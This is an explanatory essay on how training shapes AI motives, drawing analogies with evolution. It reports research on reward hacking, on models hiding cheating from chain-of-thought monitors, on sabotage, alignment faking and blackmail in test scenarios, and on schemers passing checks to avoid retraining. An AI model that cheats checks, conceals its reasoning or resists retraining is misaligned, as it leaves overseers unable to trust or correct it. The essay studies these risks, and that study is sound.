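| The solution has a short description | Encoding cost |
| Many parameter settings produce it | How often mutation produces a trait |
| It needs only small parameters | The cost of building and running brain machinery |
| Training finds it early | Mutational accessibility |

A solution with a short description can still be hard to learn, just as a direct nerve in the giraffe's neck would be easy to describe but hard to evolve. For example, it takes one sentence to tell a network to detect whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. But a network that uses only 29 of the switches can do no better than one that guesses, so the gradient provides almost no information about how to improve.

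A solution that many parameter settings produce is easier to reach by chance. Mutational accessibility also depends on whether the intermediate steps are harmful.

Small parameters matter because developers often penalize large ones. The training program then minimizes

*E* + λ Σ θ²,

where *E* is the error, θ stands for each parameter in turn and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two solutions with the same error can differ in this penalty, as two motives that lead to the same behaviour can differ in how much energy the brain spends on them.

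### Why random settings favour simple rules

A very small network illustrates the second meaning. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. The parameters *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 possible settings.

| Rule the network follows | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always no | 12 |
| Always yes | 4 |
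| Yes if the first input is 1 | 1 |
| Yes if both inputs are 1 | 1 |
| Yes if exactly one input is 1 | 0 |

There are 16 possible rules. The two that ignore the inputs take up 16 of the 27 settings, eleven others have one setting each, and three have none.

In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis showed that many systems share this bias. They considered any *map*, or fixed procedure, that turns an input, such as a gene sequence or a list of parameters, into an output. If someone picks inputs at random, the probability of getting output *x* has an upper limit:

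*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*).

*K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *x*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, an output that takes 10 bits to describe appears at most once in 1,024 tries on average, and one that takes 30 bits at most once in about a billion.

The limit exists because a common output always has a short description. Anyone who knows the map can work out how often each output appears and give the most common ones the shortest codes. An output that appears once in 1,024 tries gets a code of about 10 bits, so an output that can't be described in fewer than 30 bits must be much rarer. The map must be easy to describe, because decoding an output also takes a description of the map. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) explains that there must also be many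 more inputs than outputs, and reports that the limit works well for RNA folding, systems of differential equations, a model of financial trading and neural networks.

The formula sets only a maximum, so a simple output can also be rare. Nobody can calculate *K*(*x*) exactly, so researchers usually estimate it by how far a program can compress the output.

In biology, Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that this bias helps explain why so many molecular structures are simple and symmetrical. Random mutations produce such structures more often, so selection has more of them to work with. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) suggests another explanation, that the best solution to a physical problem is often simple because the laws behind the problem are simple. Both explanations can be true, but the second doesn't involve mutation, so a trait's simplicity is not in itself evidence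 that mutation favoured it.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied the same reasoning to the map from a neural network's parameters to its behaviour. They gave a network random parameters billions of times. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, so it could have followed any of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rules. If every rule had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice, but simple rules appeared repeatedly.

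Training isn't random sampling, so this result alone doesn't show what gradient descent will find. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), later published in *Nature Communications*, Chris Mingard and colleagues combined how often random parameters produce a rule with how well the rule fits the training data, and accurately predicted which rules trained networks learned. They tested this on small problems with inputs of 0 and 1. Nobody has measured the description length of a motive such as honesty or hunger, so the formula gives only a loose reason to expect simple motives.

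### Networks that took the easy cue

Early experiments on simplicity bias gave networks two equally reliable cues. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to colour photographs. Every picture in one class had a zero and a car, and every picture in the other had a one and a truck, so a network could sort the pictures by digit, by vehicle or by both.

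The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the pictures reduced performance to the level of guessing, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. This held for four standard types of image-recognition network. In similar tests on artificial data, adding more complex cues that also predicted the answer did not make networks use them.

Learning the digit first can explain this. In training with squared error, the push on each parameter is proportional to the gap between the network's answer and the correct one. Once the network has closed 90 per cent of that gap by using the digit, the push towards learning about vehicles is a tenth as strong. Selection for a fitness goal would have been similarly weakened in animals whose drives already produced most of the right behaviour.

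In these experiments, researchers had to decide what counted as a cue, which is easy when a picture has two halves but hard in most real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, therefore defined simplicity bias more generally, as a network's reliance on only a few combinations of its inputs even though others would also help. They proved that networks with one hidden layer can have this bias.

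A preference for simple cues can also affect what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

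The agent still got the coin fairly often because the coin was often on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that only ran and jumped to the right. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters rather than to seek the coin, since it also ran past coins and got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall.

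The agent learned to seek the coin if the coin was away from the right-hand end often enough during training. The frequency required varied by game.

| Training | Behaviour when the reward was somewhere new |
|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
| Coin in a random place in 2% of levels | Sought the coin much more often |
| Coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of every level | Found coins anywhere in the level |
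| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Went to the corner |
| Cheese anywhere in a small area near that corner | Still relied on location until the area was quite large |

The result for the rightmost 20 per cent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, and the other results come from Langosco and colleagues. The maze is the more worrying case, because the agent kept relying on location after it no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

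Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it relied on colour more than shape. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest. After training where keys were scarce, it was tested where they were plentiful, and it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although extra keys earned nothing. The keys were useful only as a means to something else, as food is for an animal.

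### A hint that is often wrong

Language models can also learn to follow a cue that often misleads them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four possible answers. The prompt also included a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run.

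After training, the researchers tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, changing their answer when the hint changed. Hints had almost no effect on models from the other runs.

With four options, a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, so following it would not have raised those models' scores. A hint that is right half the time helps a model whose own arithmetic is right less often than that. Arithmetic that poor is plausible for a model with only half a billion parameters, and would explain why the cue survived even though it was wrong in half the training questions. A model that was good at arithmetic would have scored worse by following the hints. In CoinRun, separating the cue from the goal in 2 per cent of levels was enough to change behaviour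 considerably, but an agent there could see the coin and run to it, whereas the arithmetic model had to calculate the answer.

Soubki and colleagues tracked the change with the *Price equation*, a formula for how selection shifts a trait's average level between generations, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation reduces to

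Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

Here *T* is the share of answers with the trait, *s* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without, and ω is the factor by which training has multiplied each answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if ω is higher on average for answers with the trait than for the rest. For example, suppose a model follows the hint in 40 per cent of its answers, and an update makes each of those answers 1.2 times as probable. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the share rises to 48 per cent.

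The same equation describes selection on birds' tails or moths' wings, with ω as relative fitness. In the arithmetic experiment, it accounted for the change in how much the models followed hints to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint decides every answer. But it explains a change only after the fact and can't predict the next one without further assumptions about how the model will change.

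In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* correct answers and selection *of* agreement with the user. Soubki and colleagues call this kind of side effect *trait hitchhiking* and suggest that developers track unwanted traits throughout training, not just at the end.

### What is simple for a pretrained model

The main objection to expecting gradient descent to prefer simple cues is that simplicity depends on what a system already represents. The CoinRun agent started with random parameters, so it had no concept of a coin, and "go right" was much easier to learn than "get the coin". A language model already has many abstract concepts after pretraining.

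The mathematics of description length allows for this. Two languages can give the same thing descriptions of different lengths, but the difference can't exceed a constant:

*K*₁(*x*) ≤ *K*₂(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of a program that translates from the second language to the first. For very long descriptions, the constant hardly matters. For a motive it can matter enormously, because the translator may have to contain everything that a network would need to know about people in order to understand honesty.

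By Carlsmith's arithmetic, a link to a model's concept of honesty might need only 14 bits, while links to twenty separate cues for an honest-sounding answer would need 280. An abstract goal could therefore take fewer bits to specify in a pretrained model than the cues that stand in for it.

Some evidence suggests that training can easily reach abstract traits in pretrained models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of selected questions unrelated to code, which they named *emergent misalignment*. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later trained models on bad medical advice, and these too became harmful more generally. To confine the harm to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution, being harmful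 across subjects, also fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the parameters, so it was simpler in the third sense as well.

Good traits can spread in the same way. In June 2026 OpenAI described mixing a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into a larger reinforcement learning run. The model improved on dozens of tests of deception, harmful advice and other behaviour, including tests in areas the training hadn't covered, even when the trait training came from a single area. A set of narrow habits would not easily explain that, but a general concern to please graders might, because most of those tests also reward behaviour that graders like. The model was also harder to steer towards harm, which fits a real change of values somewhat better than a concern to please graders.

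Pretraining may also let random changes produce new skills. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that models specialized in many different tasks are densely packed around a pretrained model's parameters. Its training method tries random changes to those parameters, keeps the ones that work and combines the resulting models' answers. In an untrained network, as in an animal, a random change would rarely produce a new skill. The finding is about skills, though, not motives.

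How easily training can reach a motive also depends on how often the model already acts on it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to updating a belief, where the final probability depends on both the starting probability and the evidence. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a motive by 1.1. A motive that drives one attempt in ten needs about 23 updates to reach even odds, while one that drives one attempt in 10,000 needs about 97, and by then the first motive may have taken over. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

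The objection weakens the case that gradient descent prefers simple cues, but it doesn't show that a model will learn the intended goal, because pretraining makes the goal of getting a high score easy to learn too.

### Varied training and varied habitats

Developers can choose how varied training is, and that choice may affect which of those goals training favours. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

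Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the framework, had explored this idea in a toy model, *Physics of RL*. In the model, an agent can approach each task either by using a local skill that ignores the grader or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. The agent uses an approach more often after it succeeds, and gets better at it with practice. Some of that improvement carries over to other environments.

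Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts and local skills don't carry over between environments. Suppose also that, for the skill of reasoning about the grader, ten attempts elsewhere give as much practice as one attempt in the environment itself. The table shows how much practice each approach gets per environment if the agent uses it on every attempt.

| Environments | Practice for a local skill | Practice for reasoning about the grader |
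|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,090 |

Reasoning about the grader gets about twice as much practice as each local skill with ten environments, and about 100 times as much with 1,000. In Meinke's simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started out very rare, as long as it had an average skill advantage and carried over at least as well as local skills.

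Readers questioned several of these assumptions. A model that knows what the grader rewards still has to write the program, so reward-seeking may depend on local skills instead of competing with them. One reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked carries over too, so a variety of tasks doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over that aim, though mistakes by the grader can favor it.

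This also explains why variety seems to help in CoinRun and to do harm here. In both cases it removes strategies that work only locally. In CoinRun, the developers wanted the agent to get the coin, and getting it earned the reward, so removing the local strategy left the right goal. An imperfect grader can reward something the developers don't want, so removing local strategies can leave a goal they didn't intend.

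The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on that reasoning, from *reward hacking*, in which it does something unintended that scores well, whatever its reasoning. He thinks current models are fairly consistently reward-seekers. He cites models that hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, although training had surely never rewarded them for that. He attributes the hacking to the pursuit of a high score, but a strong desire to finish the task might also have led to it.

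*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect didn't appear, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model side with its grader. But o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to test whether variety matters.

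Varied habitats put a similar pressure on animals, but the result can depend on what they can inherit. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model to copies of an AI agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same randomly chosen situation. They inherit a rule that can weigh two objectives differently in each situation, and selection favours the rule with the fastest long-run growth. Such a lineage could adapt to variety by evolving a separate response to each situation, with no general strategy. But selection would act on each response only when its situation arose, so the response to a situation that arises once in 1,000 generations would improve slowly.

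Many animals that live in varied places rely on learning. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves when people released them in new regions. Brown rats live in sewers, barns and seabird colonies, and they learn what to eat in each. But neither the birds nor the rats seem to have developed a goal of maximizing fitness. A rat's hunger is useful in all three places, so variety created selection pressure to improve how rats find food and much less pressure to change what they want.

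## Feedback on outcomes compared with supervision of reasoning and internals

A rat that finds food gets the same benefit whatever made it look. Reinforcement learning also fails to distinguish between motives when its feedback depends only on results. A coding model that passes every test gets the full reward whether its goal was to help the user, satisfy the grader or get released so that it could pursue some other aim. But developers, unlike natural selection, can read a model's reasoning, tell it what they want and measure activity inside it.

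### Which motives earn full marks

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat a model's behaviour as the product of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They define a motive as a pattern that favours whatever actions the model believes will bring about a particular outcome.

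Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that judges its answers. They draw the causes and effects as a graph, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's actions determine how many tests the code passes and how much the judge likes the answer.
2. These two results determine the reward.
3. The reward determines which patterns training strengthens, and so which ones have influence once the developers put the model to work.
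4. A pattern with influence at that stage can bring about later things, such as long-term power for the model.

We can predict how well a motive will do by finding its object in this chain and checking whether pursuing that object would also increase the motive's own influence. Three kinds of motive can do as well as possible. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence itself, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* pursue something that comes after influence, so they seek influence as a means to it. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the judge, that together produce the highest score. An animal with proxy drives is most like a kludge, while an animal with a fitness goal would be most like a fitness-seeker that pursued influence for its own sake.

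An object's place in the causal chain doesn't always determine whether training will strengthen a motive to pursue it. Suppose a model is motivated to raise the number in the log file that records its reward. If it can do so only by passing tests, training will strengthen this motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward that the training program uses, it can satisfy the motive without training strengthening it. Similarly, contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

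A model with the motive that developers intend may not earn the highest score. Suppose 5 of every 100 tasks have a faulty test that rejects correct code. A model that wants to write correct code passes the other 95, while a model with a rival motive, such as wanting to pass the tests, passes all 100 by writing whatever the tests accept.

| What the model wants | When a test is faulty | When developers openly offer a high reward for a harmful act |
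|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Fails the test | Refuses |
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts |
| Influence after release | Passes it | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
| Long-term power | Passes it | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
| A kludge of narrow aims | Passes it | Depends on the aims |

Mallen and Shlegeris call the offer in the last column an honest test. It can expose a model that simply wants reward, but a model that wants long-term power refuses the offer, as a well-intentioned model does.

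When several motives score equally well, other factors decide between them, which Mallen and Shlegeris group as *priors*. One is the head start that common motives have over rare ones. If each round of training multiplies a motive's influence in proportion to its score, a motive that passes 100 tests gains about 5 per cent per round on an honest motive that passes 95. If it starts with a thousandth of the honest motive's influence, it needs about 135 rounds to equal it. The honest motive, which is the intended one, can therefore survive imperfect tests if it starts far ahead and training ends soon enough. Many current models probably finish training without some forms of cheating that would have scored well, because they never happened to try them.

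Other priors conflict. A single general aim may take fewer parameters to represent than a kludge of habits, but the kludge may work faster. Many possible long-term aims could each produce a schemer, though a commenter objected that counting them proves little without knowing which aims networks tend to learn. A schemer that never has to do anything except earn reward might lose its original aim and end up wanting reward. Mallen and Shlegeris don't put numbers on these factors, so their model is more useful for listing candidate motives than for choosing among them. They also define motives broadly enough to describe any behaviour, so behaviour in training could never refute the model.

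Mallen later wrote that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what advanced AI systems want. It also leaves out most of culture. The fall in Brazilian birth rates after soap operas arrived suggests that much of what people want comes from other people rather than from selection. Copies of an AI system that share notes or a memory could likewise pass on aims that training never rewarded.

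### Marking the steps as well as the answer

In mathematics, a wrong argument can reach the right answer, and feedback on outcomes alone rewards it. *Process supervision* also gives feedback on the reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school problems. Feedback on answers was enough to produce correct answers and needed little labelling, but feedback on steps, or an approximation of it, helped when the reasoning also had to be right.

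In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying those probabilities. Ten steps that are each 98 per cent likely to be right give a score of 0.82. If one of them is only 30 per cent likely to be right, the score drops to 0.25.

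Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for each step of a solution and another on final answers alone, then used each to choose the best of 100 solutions to recent exam questions. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the model trained on final answers. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, but step feedback also gave better results in a smaller experiment where only the kind of feedback differed. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because a label on a step shows where a solution went wrong.

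In these experiments the labels trained only the judge. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from the judge's scores, so the results can't show how step feedback would have changed its reasoning or motives. If developers use such a judge in reinforcement learning, it can penalize a right answer that rests on a bad argument, but it evaluates only the steps the model writes. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that process supervision doesn't disadvantage a schemer, which would write whatever steps the judge approved. Process supervision could, however, make training less likely to favour aims such as winning customers or making money, because reward would no longer depend on achieving them.

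### How a penalty can teach concealment

Models trained to reason at length usually write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that if developers reward only the answer, nothing directly pushes the reasoning to look good, so it may include intentions that the answer hides. For example, models that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

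In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers reward reasoning that looks good. They had one model monitor the reasoning of another that was learning to cheat on coding tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the other model's actions. The researchers then reduced the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. Under strong enough pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

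For example, suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40 per cent of the time, cheating always passes them, and the monitor deducts one point when the reasoning mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says so | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't say so | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating the worst choice but leaves silent cheating as the best, which creates an incentive for silence that didn't exist before. Training with the penalty leads to honesty only if the model never tries cheating silently, or if something else catches the cheating in the code itself.

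A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalizes bad intentions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original outputs. With a larger penalty, the models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then cheated anyway. When a reader deleted the reasoning from one of these models' responses, the model still cheated in all 20 cases. Apparently, the reasoning neither affected the cheating nor concealed a hidden plan. The comparison between penalty sizes covers only a few runs, so the larger penalty may not have caused the misleading reasoning.

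Korbak and colleagues also warn of indirect pressure on reasoning. Because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, training a model to give pleasant answers could make its reasoning more pleasant and less informative. They do not rule out supervising reasoning, however, and say that developers might accept a small loss of visibility in exchange for a large improvement in behaviour.

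The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to make their reasoning more informative about their outputs, without labelling any particular behaviour as bad. The method substantially restored the usefulness of reasoning in models whose reasoning had become less useful, including some that had been under pressure from a monitor. Informative reasoning is a better training target than reasoning that sounds innocent. But mentioning a motive that made no difference to the output during training would not make the reasoning more informative, so the model could still leave that motive out.

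On hard tasks, current models have to write out some of the relevant reasoning because they need the text as working memory. But this visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record as models improve, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

### The same reward with a different instruction

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the models could pass the tests by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave elsewhere. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable and the reward for it stayed the same, the models still learned to cheat but mostly did not misbehave in other ways. Researchers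 call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints at ways to cheat. They then measured misbehaviour with simulated conversations and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and one where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat misbehaved more than models that did not. But when the training prompt added that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", cheating models misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to cheat.

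The reward can't explain this difference, because both groups earned it in the same way. A likely explanation is that gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the rewarded text, so the change to the parameters can depend on the model's motive even though the score doesn't. If a model cheats when it thinks its developers would object, what gets strengthened may include a disregard for what they want. If they have said they don't mind, the model can cheat in the same way just by following instructions.

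The permissive prompt might also have taught the models to cheat only when they have permission. The tests for wider misbehaviour didn't include that prompt, so a bad tendency could have remained undetected. Either way, the models turned out differently even though the same behaviour received the same score.

The effect does not always appear. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got their models to cheat consistently but saw wider misbehaviour only in some runs and on some tests. They also tried six versions of the prompt on one small model, with one run each, and found no clear benefit from permission.

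Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Partway through training, they began telling a model that was already cheating to never cheat, in terms as strong as "terrible and evil". The model cheated less for a while, then resumed. Its scores on wider misbehaviour barely changed, which suggests that defying the developers isn't enough to make a model worse in general.

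One reason may be that the model never mentioned the warning in its reasoning, so it may have ignored the instruction without learning anything about defiance. Another may be its background knowledge. Anthropic's researchers and Jose and Stastny told their models about the cheats, in documents or the prompt, while Yudelson and Ivanov let theirs discover the cheats during training. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking could lead a model to treat it as a single trait and connect that trait with a malicious character. Their models did misbehave more broadly when trained directly on examples of insecure code. The wider effects of a reward therefore seem to depend on what a model already associates with the rewarded behaviour.

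### Teaching reasons in advance

Permission in a prompt applies to one training run at a time, but developers can also try to teach a model general reasons for acting well. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles for its Claude models with a new constitution, which explains why they should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the document in training, partly by having Claude write example conversations and rank possible answers by how well they fit it. The training therefore uses both the document's explanations and judgements about whether a model's words fit the document.

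An explanation could guide a model in situations that no grader anticipated. Natural selection could make an ancestor like sugar, but it had no way to explain that she should like it only as long as it kept her healthy. Still, a model might learn to repeat an explanation without acting on it, and judges who read its answers might not notice.

Jose and Stastny demonstrated a gap of this kind. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as good because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates, and approved of examples of its own cheating. If the belief had worked as the permissive prompt did, learning to cheat should have done little further harm.

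Instead, the models that had read the documents misbehaved more than those that had not. Their misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that learned to cheat without the documents or a permissive prompt. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, even though they also taught the model to speak well of reward hacking.

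Training on documents did work when the model had no existing association to overcome. A model trained on documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences gave more answers of this kind to ethical questions once it had learned to cheat. Learning to cheat without those documents had no such effect. It seems easier to add a connection between two ideas than to break one that pretraining established.

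This experiment is a reason to be cautious about judging a model's values by what it says, but it doesn't show that training on a constitution fails. The documents contained about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), while pretraining uses trillions. Anthropic's training is probably much more extensive than this experiment, and the constitution discusses inoculation prompting.

### Reading and adjusting internal activity

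A more direct approach is to measure what happens inside the network. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues described *persona vectors*, which represent traits such as sycophancy as patterns of activity. To find one, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first:

*v* = average *h* (with the trait) − average *h* (without it).

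Here *h* is a list of numbers that describes the activity in one layer of the network. If the current activity points strongly in the direction of *v*, the model is probably about to show the trait. Researchers can also change the activity while the model runs:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*.

A positive α makes the trait stronger and a negative one makes it weaker.

Researchers can add a vector to a model during training as well as read it to check the model. Chen and colleagues trained models on data that would normally make them more sycophantic or malicious, while adding the vector for the unwanted trait. The models acquired less of the trait. The logic resembles that of a permissive prompt. If the added vector already pushes the model towards flattery, gradient descent doesn't need to change the parameters as much to produce it. The researchers then remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

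Internal measurements have an advantage over written reasoning because, as Mallen and Shlegeris note, a model can choose its words but may have no deliberate control over how its computations look to someone measuring them. The measurements can still be wrong, since the vector depends on the examples researchers used to find it. For example, a vector for sycophancy might track a gushing tone and miss a model that agrees with its users in a dry tone.

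Using the measurement as a training target adds another risk. Suppose two groups of neurons can each produce flattery, and a vector detects only the first. Penalizing the reading could weaken the first group and leave the second to produce the flattery. The reading would fall to zero while the flattery continued, even though no part of the model had planned to hide it. Baker's model stopped writing about its cheating under similar pressure.

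### When checks become a form of selection

Developers can avoid training against a check by using it only to decide whether to release a model. But if they retrain whenever a model fails, the check still selects among models. Suppose that of every 100 training runs, 60 produce a model with good motives, 30 produce one with bad motives that the check can detect, and 10 produce one with bad motives that it can't. Developers who retrain until a model passes will release a good model in 60 cases out of 70. The share of models with bad motives falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent, but all of those that remain have motives the check can't detect, and such models were only 10 per cent of the total before selection.

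In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, a model that simply wants reward can behave in ways that score well in training but reveal what it wants in a check such as the honest test. A schemer wants to be released, so it has a reason to do well in both training and the check. Korbak and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem. If developers read models' reasoning to find weaknesses in their tests and fix only the ones they find, over many training runs they may favour models that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

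A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If a measurement of internal activity catches half of the models that the first check misses, 5 of 65 released models (about 8 per cent) will have bad motives. The second check helps much less if it misses the same models as the first. This could happen if researchers calibrated the internal measurement on models that wrote openly about cheating.
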